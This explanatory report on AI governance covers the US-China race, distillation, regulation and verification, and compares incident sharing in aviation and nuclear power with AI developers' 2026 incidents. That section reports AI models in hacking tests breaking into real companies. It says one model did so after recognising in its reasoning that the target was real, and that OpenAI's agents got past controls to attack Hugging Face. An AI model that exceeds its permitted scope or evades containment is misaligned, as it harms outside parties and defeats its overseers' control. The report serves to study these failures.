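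International summits on responsible military AI have produced only voluntary declarations. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed one in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed another, but the United States and China declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself more than its enemies do.

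The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In November 2025, 156 states in a General Assembly committee voted for a resolution urging progress towards an agreement. Five voted against it, including the United States and Russia. The resolution is not binding, and the expert talks on a possible treaty work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

The law of war already applies to armed forces that use AI. They must distinguish civilians from military targets and avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. But the law does not specify how reliable a targeting model must be or give one state the right to inspect another's models.

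## Rival states: would one country's slowdown help the other?

No state has the right to inspect another's models. American politicians' most common argument against slowing AI development is that China would keep going and overtake the United States. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". In September 2026, Trump put the lead at a year or more and said the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

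Amodei wants a slower pace, but he accepts part of this argument. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the governance researcher Zilan Qian quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that don't slow down will pull ahead.

The argument assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk disputes this. It estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't follow American ones so closely. If that is right, an American slowdown would slow China too.

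### How large is the gap?

Epoch AI compared released models and found that Chinese ones have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's analyst would add about two months, bringing the real gap closer to nine, because American companies hold finished models back longer than Chinese companies do.

The larger figure rests mainly on computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese developers recover 6.5 months of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It based this estimate on evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments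 with R1. 80,000 Hours compares the gain from distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

These numbers are consistent if every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time. A sixteenfold increase is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months, and a fourfold increase, or two doublings, is worth 6.5 months.

The evidence on distillation is thin, however, and some of the 6.5 months may come from Chinese developers using their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this, since companies with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements. But if efficiency explained half of the 6.5 months, China would be only about 10 months behind without American help, and an American slowdown would slow China less.

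### How American work speeds up Chinese models

ChinaTalk calls the whole effect "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Only some of the channels behind it depend on when American companies release their models.

| Channel | How it helps a follower | If American companies release later |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The follower trains on a stronger model's answers | It starts later |
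| Training environments | The follower buys the same practice tasks months later, far more cheaply | Little changes unless sellers also wait |
| Published or leaked methods | The follower skips experiments that failed | Some methods stay secret for longer |
| Theft | Spies take weights or research secrets | Little changes |
| American chips | The follower buys, smuggles or rents them | Nothing changes |

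Distillation happens on a large scale. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with Claude and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot, which Anthropic also accused, says Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture.

American companies have since made copying harder by hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But customers who use a model for programming still see the code and most of the steps the model takes, and they can check the code by running it. This makes programming skill hard to protect from copying, and it is also the skill that matters most for automated AI research and cyberattacks.

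China also gets computing power from abroad, and estimates of how much vary widely. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented overseas computing at about a fifth of China's supply, while ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, published days earlier, puts it at two-fifths. The Institute for Progress estimates that it is nearly a quarter, and that smuggled chips provide another fifth, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

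On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this renting. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* argues that the rule could add six months to the American lead if the department enforces it. The rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia.

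Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mostly slows updates to existing models, while limits on rented chips affect the pretraining of new ones (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Zhipu has missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The reports about both companies rely on anonymous sources, and companies facing new controls may exaggerate the damage so that Washington thinks it has done enough, or play it down to reassure investors.

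### Two ways of slowing down

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American slowdown. In one, the government limits what companies use to make progress, such as computing power or AI that automates research. The table applies the rate of 3.25 months per doubling to a cut in American computing power, once the cut has taken full effect. It treats drafting in two ways because the estimates don't show whether drafting halves any gap or always saves 6.5 months.

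| Share of computing given up | Lead from computing alone | Lead if drafting closes half | Lead if drafting saves 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Three-quarters | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

American developers could thus give up half their computing power and keep at least half their lead. The middle column of drafting estimates is probably more accurate for large cuts, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that such limits would eliminate a sizeable part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

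A limit on automated research could set American research back further, because its effect would grow with time. If automation made American research 50% faster, to use an invented figure, giving it up for one year would forgo six months of progress at the old speed, and giving it up for two years would forgo twelve. How much China gained from this would depend on whether its developers had enough chips to automate their own research.

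In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep building but spend longer testing finished models before releasing them. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January. If it releases the model immediately, Chinese developers might match it in July. If it waits until July, they can't start distilling the model before then and might not match it until the following January. The American company's real lead would be about twelve months, although customers comparing released models would still see a six-month gap. Holding the model for much longer would add little to the lead, because Chinese developers would reach the same capability without distilling it after about 13 months.

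The two policies also reduce different dangers. A longer hold gives testers time to find faults and delays the day when anyone can download an equivalent open-weight model. It does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the company, where models can also do harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. Limits on computing or automated research would slow that growth, but would also shorten the lead somewhat.

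### How the lead could still disappear

Amodei's warning is correct if the stop lasts long enough. If American developers stopped completely, Chinese developers could learn from models already on the market and catch up in about seven months. Going further would require original work. By ChinaTalk's estimates, China's original work is 13 to 14 months behind America's, so China would take the lead only after a stop of more than a year. This assumes that Chinese developers would keep their current pace without new American models to learn from.

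An American slowdown might make Chinese companies more independent. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that Zhang thinks copying Claude can help a company keep closing the gap but can hardly take it past Claude. A slowdown would give other Chinese companies the same reason to develop their own methods, and Chinese researchers have already made important advances in efficiency.

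Chips could also affect whether one country's slowdown would help the other. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, so the new rule will hurt them less than it hurts Moonshot.

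Qian thinks other supposed Chinese advantages matter less. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Researchers haven't returned to China in large numbers either. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer. Without one, a lead of any size can seem too small to justify slowing down.

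Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, and Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) says Chinese policymakers have strong reasons to concentrate on self-sufficiency in chips and lower costs. If those are its aims, China might not use an American pause to get ahead. But its aims could change quickly if its leaders came to believe that superintelligence was close.

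Holding models back for a few extra months or moderately cutting computing power therefore seems compatible with an American lead. The case for a unilateral slowdown of more than a year is much weaker, and would depend on an agreement with China or on controls that keep China short of chips.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another dialogue by November.

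The two governments described the agreement differently. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term. Chinese statements continued to refer to artificial intelligence. The more serious problem is that both accounts left out details of the incident channel. The Greek news site InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and didn't say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

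On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover testing advanced models before release, keeping AI under human control and reporting serious incidents directly. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that he didn't say whether the channel was working.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account said only that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti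 nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") notes that it didn't mention armed forces. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement in 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with China but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had opposed regulation because it might help China, so the announcement was a notable change, at least in what he said.

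According to Taiwan's United Daily News, Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the September dialogue, and the next was due on 27 November. Whether it took place is unconfirmed. By then, the chip rule had strained relations. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule and that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. An incident channel would be useful even between hostile governments, since it could stop one from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack, but neither the US nor China has promised to slow down.

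### One release under several sets of rules

National laws differ too much to set a common limit. The table shows their main requirements for releasing a frontier model.

| Jurisdiction | Main duties | How a developer could avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Not offer the model in the EU |
| US federal government | No general duty to test; the White House accord is voluntary | Nothing to avoid |
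| California, with a similar New York law due in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents | Very hard for a company based there |
| China | Pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the mainland public | Offer no public service there |
| United Kingdom | No general duty; AISI tests models by agreement | Nothing to avoid |

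If a large company in San Francisco finishes a model above the European and Californian thresholds for computing power, it must publish a report under California law, but it can launch in the United States and Britain the same day without anyone's approval. It can delay the European launch or leave Europe out, as Meta did in 2024 when its licence for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. A company that stays out loses European customers but avoids Europe's stricter duties. European hospitals gain little protection, because a criminal elsewhere can still use the model to attack them.

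When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, people in Europe can download them immediately. European law can apply even to a free release, but a developer with no business in Europe has little to lose by ignoring it. In *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion held after Kimi K3's launch, ChinaTalk staff asked whether even Beijing had a way to catch a dangerous model before its developer published the weights.

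Most of these duties begin only when a developer offers a model to others. A company could avoid them by keeping a powerful model private and using it to build the next one, as in ChinaTalk's second scenario. California is a partial exception because it requires large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from internal use.

American safety rules are unlikely to decide the race with China by themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says the main proposals would have the biggest companies publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. It calls these measures relatively cheap. None requires a long delay, so they also do little to slow the growth of capabilities.

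### Institutes and a global pact

Government AI institutes try to narrow these differences by agreeing on how to test models. The United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and others formed an international network of them in 2024, and its members have since run joint tests. The network can't block a release, but common methods would make it easier for one country to trust another's results. China isn't a member, but the British and American institutes have jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

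Britain has called for a global pact on AI. China wants a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. But Trump told the 2026 APEC summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A smaller step may be more realistic. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, suggests that the two powers next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could agree on these minimum requirements even if they still disputed who should lead.

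### What could one state check in another?

A joint slowdown would need monitoring as well as shared tests. States could check physical equipment much more easily than what people do with it.

| Limit | What states could check now | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Sales and customs records, some chip locations | Smuggled chips and chips made at home |
| Size of data centres | Buildings and power supply, from satellite images | What the chips inside are doing |
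| Size of a training run | Operators' records, if they cooperate | Secret runs, or runs split between sites |
| Automated research | Very little | Most of it, because it looks like ordinary use of a model |
| Human control of weapons | Very little | A change of software |

Chip records are imperfect but useful. Smugglers have put false labels on Nvidia chips, and one network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Yet when Malaysia began to require export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. On 30 November, Nvidia said it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, Mint reports.

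Training runs are harder to check, and a limit on the largest ones would now miss most of the work. Qian cites estimates by SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while later stages of training rose from 5% to 55%. Those stages can consist of many smaller jobs. A released model sometimes gives clues to how its developer trained it, but only after the training is over. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could get only by renting or smuggling.

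American chip controls may also make a future agreement harder to verify. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, and American companies can count and locate these chips more easily than any others. The controls give China a strong reason to replace American chips with Huawei's, which the United States would find much harder to track without Chinese cooperation.

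## Accident reports: warnings that did not reach other organisations

Developers could learn from one another's accidents. When several organisations use similar technology, one organisation's near miss can warn the others of a danger before it harms them, provided that they hear of it in time. Fragmentation could hinder this, because each organisation keeps its own records and has reasons to hide its failures. Investigators in aviation and nuclear power have traced how particular warnings failed to reach other organisations, and the AI incidents of 2026 allow a similar but less complete reconstruction.

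### A misread approach to Dulles

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was flying to Washington National Airport when high crosswinds there forced it to divert to nearby Dulles. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was 44 miles out, at 7,000 feet. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet. The aircraft hit a mountainside at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

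The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) attributes the crash to a misunderstanding about what pilots and controllers were each responsible for. Pilots had come to rely on controllers to direct them by radar. The captain believed that a controller would clear him without an altitude limit only if the descent was safe. His chart gave a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for the stretch before a point named Round Hill, though its side view didn't show this properly. He noticed the figure, discussed it with his crew and decided that the clearance still let him go lower.

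About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline (United, by later accounts) had made the same mistake on the same approach. They were down to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out, before Round Hill, but landed safely and noticed the error when they reviewed the approach afterwards. They reported it under a programme their airline had started that January, which promised pilots anonymity and no punishment.

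The airline investigated by contacting the Dulles tower and going through the chart with several of its pilots. They all read it correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator. It did send its own crews a notice, explaining that "cleared for approach" generally leaves them on their own and telling them to check the other minimum altitudes before starting down. The crew of Flight 514 needed this advice, but the notice went only to the other airline's pilots.

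The airline's contact with the tower achieved little. Afterwards, its representative believed that controllers would wait to clear a flight until it was about 30 nautical miles from the airport, and would watch it on radar unless they were busy. Controllers cleared Flight 514 well before it reached that point.

The NTSB thought that open reporting and a proper investigation of the October incident might have spread the warning widely and in time. Even so, a warning might not have prevented the crash, since the captain had the correct altitude in front of him and talked himself out of following it. The US Air Force and TWA itself had also told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase. The NTSB found that the FAA had not responded to these long-standing concerns, and listed that inaction as a contributing cause. The crash could therefore have happened even if airlines had shared every near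 miss with the FAA.

### Why pilots report to NASA

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crash prompted calls for voluntary, confidential reporting. The FAA started a programme in May 1975, but because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, pilots had reason to hesitate before reporting their own mistakes to it. NASA, which has no such power, took over the collection of reports in April 1976. A NASA bulletin marked the twentieth anniversary of the programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), in 1996.

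A pilot, controller or mechanic who has made or seen a mistake can send NASA a report. An analyst may phone the sender for details before removing the names and returning the sender's identification slip. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it normally waives the penalty for anyone who reported within ten days. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. NASA sends urgent warnings to the FAA and others who can fix the problem, and publishes a monthly bulletin and a searchable database.

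The protection gives people a selfish reason to report, and airlines see one another's mistakes without learning who made them. But people choose whether to report, so the number of reports on a hazard is a poor measure of how common it is. NASA also can't order anyone to act on a warning, so the weakness the NTSB found in 1975 remains.

### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

In nuclear power, a warning got lost within a single company. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply that carried heat away from its reactor. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as it should, but it then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators thought the system was too full and turned off the emergency pumps. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes and blocked the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of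 full power, and it suffered no serious damage.

The same sequence began in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. The operators there also cut back the emergency water. But this reactor had been near full power, the leak went on for over two hours, and about half the core melted. Mike Derivan, who had been the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, defended the crew in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014).

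The manufacturer's engineers had understood the danger more than a year before:

| Date | What happened at Babcock & Wilcox |
|---|---|
| November 1977 | Joseph Kelly, an engineer, asks whether customers need clearer instructions about the emergency pumps |
| November 1977 | Frank Walters replies that the Davis-Besse operators acted correctly, given their training |
| February 1978 | Bert Dunn, a senior engineer, warns in two memos that the same event at full power could damage the core |
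| August 1978 | Donald Hallman asks another manager, Bruce Karrasch, to settle a technical objection to Dunn's advice |
| March 1979 | Nobody has settled it or sent operators the new instructions when the accident happens |

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that Dunn's warning "fell between the cracks". The letters and memos became exhibits when the commission questioned Dunn and Walters in public in July 1979. They show a real technical concern rather than a cover-up. Walters and others worried that leaving the pumps on could fill the system completely and overload it. The question then passed between departments, none of which was responsible for answering it by a set date.

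The warning didn't reach other plants by other routes either. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at the company's plants before the accident, but the company hadn't told its customers. Warnings also moved slowly within the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One of its inspectors, James Creswell, pressed his concerns about Davis-Besse for months until two commissioners heard him out six days before the accident.

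Better instructions would probably have prevented the meltdown. The President's Commission judged that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. This makes Three Mile Island a clearer case than Flight 514, because the missing advice concerned one action the operators could easily have taken. The split between manufacturer and operators mattered, but the memos stalled within a single company, so the accident is only partly evidence against fragmentation.

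### How the operators' institute works

The Three Mile Island accident convinced American utilities that the worst-run plant could ruin them all. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US nuclear plant operator belongs to it. INPO's analysts read fault reports from all the plants, pick out the serious ones and send every operator a list of actions to take. Its inspectors later check whether each plant has taken them, which NASA's system does not do.

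INPO sends a team of inspectors, some borrowed from other companies' plants, to each plant for about two weeks roughly every two years. They watch operators at work and know from experience which shortcuts to look for. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

INPO keeps its grades confidential, so staff can speak fairly openly without giving evidence to critics of nuclear power. But it gives the grades to the company's chief executive, and at a private yearly meeting chief executives learn how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums, so a poor grade costs a company money as well as embarrassing its chief executive in front of peers.

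When peer pressure fails, INPO relies on the regulator, the NRC. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the chairman and president soon left. Without the NRC's power to close a plant, the company might have gone on ignoring INPO.

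Confidentiality also prevents the public from checking whether INPO is too lenient with its members. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years, and both INPO and the NRC had missed it. The industry already knew about this kind of leak, so the plant had the warning but failed to act on it.

### The AI incidents of 2026

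AI developers had a series of similar accidents in 2026. Most happened in "capture the flag" tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. These tests measure how dangerous a model could be if a hacker used it, so testers often switch off its usual safeguards.

| Developer and setting | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When others learned of it |
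|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Irregular's tests: three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic contacted victims on 27 July; public on 30 July |
| Google, Irregular's tests: three companies | May | Late July | Public on 18 September; date victims were told not published |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests: one website | Not published | 29 July | Public on 4 August |
| Meta, Irregular's tests: an outside service | Not published | Late July | Public in early August |
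| OpenAI, internal tests: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July |
| OpenAI and another developer, British government tests | From 25 July | 3 August (OpenAI) | Public on 4 August |

Irregular, an Israeli company with roughly 45 employees (The Indian Express, *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*), tests models for several leading developers. In the tests that went wrong, the models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave them access. At least one fictional target shared its name with a real company, and models attacked the real one. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all these cases to May, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the earliest to April.

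The Hugging Face attack had a different cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's models got round the controls themselves by exploiting weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. In the British tests, AISI had deliberately switched on internet access so that models could fetch tools. It counted 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

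### How one disclosure exposed the rest

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own records. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six, from three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real systems. On 27 July it told Irregular, which hadn't known. Irregular then told the other developers, including OpenAI, which learned on 29 July that another of its models had hacked a website. OpenAI's admission of one accident thus helped it discover a second within eight days.

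This is good evidence that disclosure between rivals works, and a single developer would have had no rival to prompt it. But although all four companies could have searched their records after 21 July, public accounts indicate that only Anthropic found its own case. OpenAI and Google learned of theirs from Irregular, and so did Meta, which promised to publish a full review, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor* ("A small Israeli start-up at the centre of the incidents"). The others may also have been searching but taken longer.

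Four rivals had the same accident because they shared a supplier, Irregular, much as two power stations had the same accident because they shared Babcock & Wilcox. Shared weaknesses like this make developers' failures less independent than one would expect from the number of developers. But a shared supplier is also well placed to warn everyone. Irregular did so within a few days, while Babcock & Wilcox failed to in the 13 months after Dunn's memos.

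### Could earlier sharing have prevented later cases?

The main failure in the tests at Irregular was that nobody noticed the problem. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection before July, so there was no warning to pass on. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. But the transcripts had contained evidence since the runs took place. In all four runs that hit one of the victims, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and carried on. Anthropic concedes that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

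If someone had read the April transcripts within a week or two and told Irregular, Irregular could have closed the connection before Google's tests in May. That would probably have spared three companies. It might also have prevented the OpenAI and Meta cases, depending on their dates, which neither company has published.

It is harder to say whether an early warning would have protected Hugging Face. Closing Irregular's connection would not have fixed the weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems. A broader lesson, that models in hacking tests will attack real targets if they can reach them, might have led OpenAI to watch its tests more closely in July. But even after OpenAI had learned that lesson itself and gone through its summer pauses, one of its agents got past internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, the Press Trust of India reported.

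The British tests began four days after OpenAI's public disclosure, so a general warning was available beforehand. How AISI interpreted it isn't public. Anthropic's more specific advice, to spell out which systems are in scope, appeared on 30 July, after AISI had stopped its tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that AISI had already named the permitted and forbidden networks but had not specified what the models could do on the open internet. AISI detected the activity on the fourth day, contained it within about an hour, and told OpenAI six days later.

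### Why Google stayed quiet

Google knew about its case in late July but didn't make it public until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it in September. The company had told the victims and federal authorities. It argued that public disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised a real target, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Until the case became public, Google had been one of the few leading developers without a known security lapse, as Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, and keeping the case private had preserved that reputation.

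The delay probably caused no further accidents at Irregular, which had already warned the developers concerned and says it fixed the fault weeks before the news came out. But developers that use other testers had only public statements to rely on. On 7 August Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), although by its own later account it had already told Google. Confidentiality between a supplier and its clients can therefore prevent a warning from reaching other organisations.

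Irregular called the cases "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says that its three incidents involved three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. Knowing that there was one open connection is enough to fix the fault, but every case matters for judging how models behave when they reach a real system, because Opus 4.7 carried on while Google says Gemini stopped.

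### What AI developers have in place of NASA and INPO

| What helped sharing | Aviation | Nuclear power | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for those who report | Penalties usually waived | Confidential grades | No general immunity for companies |
| A trusted recipient | NASA, which can't punish | INPO, owned by the operators | An industry forum and government institutes, by agreement |
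| Common equipment | Same airports, charts and rules | Similar reactors | Some shared testers and cloud suppliers; secret models |
| Shared blame after an accident | Partly | Very strong | Mixed |
| A check that others act on warnings | The regulator | INPO's inspectors, then the regulator | Very little |

Shared blame is weaker in AI than in nuclear power because an AI company can win customers from a rival whose model gets out of control, while a utility usually can't take them from a neighbour whose reactor melts down. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its findings, then listed the ways in which its own incidents were less alarming. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, stressed that its model stopped in all three cases, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Companies that compete over whose accident was least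 bad have a reason to leave out awkward details. A serious enough accident could change this by leading to strict rules for every company.

The nearest thing to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum doesn't inspect or grade its members, and no insurer or regulator penalises a company that ignores its warnings. Its founding members don't include the Chinese and European developers of open-weight models. Neither Anthropic's account of its incidents nor OpenAI's post of 4 August mentions the Forum, so it is unknown whether the Forum helped spread the news.

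AI has no counterpart to the NTSB either. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to examine the Hugging Face attack, and both published their findings on the same day as the company. But invited investigators depend on the company for access because they lack the legal power to demand records. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

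Laws in California and the European Union require some developers to report serious incidents, but neither law obliges the authorities to pass a warning on to other developers quickly. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the intrusions at Irregular probably fall outside it. OpenAI's case is less clear, because the law also covers some models that deceive their developers to get round controls. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

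Developers could fix some of this without new laws. Their contracts with testers could require the testers to warn all their clients of a fault within a day or two and to publish an anonymous summary once the fault is fixed. This would be easier to defend under competition law than a joint pause. From January 2027, California's office must publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and removes the names, so other developers may learn that something went wrong without learning enough to prevent it.

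## Statistical studies of competition and safety in other industries

Accident reports can show how a warning got lost, but finding out whether competition makes accidents more common takes records of many firms over many years. Nobody has such records for AI developers, so the nearest evidence comes from other industries. Competition has been associated with worse safety in some of these industries and with equal or better safety in others.

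### Garages that pass dirty cars

Competition clearly did harm in New York State, where private garages test the emissions systems of cars. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't win customers by charging less. Drivers want to pass, and those who fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, and slightly more after controlling for the neighbourhood and the car's age, mileage and model. Only 7% of cars failed, so this rise means garages passed about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

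The main weakness is that the researchers inferred cheating from pass rates and never observed it. Three comparisons support the inference:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not respond to nearby rivals.
- Mechanics can hide faults more easily in cars built before 2001, because the rules let those cars take the test with more of their computer's self-checks incomplete. Each rival raised the pass rate of these cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones.
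- Owners of luxury cars, who seldom switch garages, got no extra leniency.

The first rival had about three times the average effect, and further rivals had an effect up to the fifth or sixth. New garages responded more strongly to rivals than established ones did. The estimates imply that new garages were stricter than established ones when they had up to four rivals nearby, and more lenient when they had five or more.

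Bennett and colleagues also describe earlier research in finance and medicine. Companies pay agencies to rate their bonds, and when a third agency entered the market, ratings rose and became less accurate. Competing liver-transplant centres put patients in intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the waiting list. Because rival centres did the same, patients ended up in roughly the same positions as they would have if every centre had been honest.

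### Airline profits and accidents

Competition could also harm safety by leaving firms with less money to spend on it. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines that had about 980 accidents from 1957 to 1986, some 120 of them fatal. She compared each airline's accident rate with its previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking a drop in profit caused by an accident for the cause of that accident.

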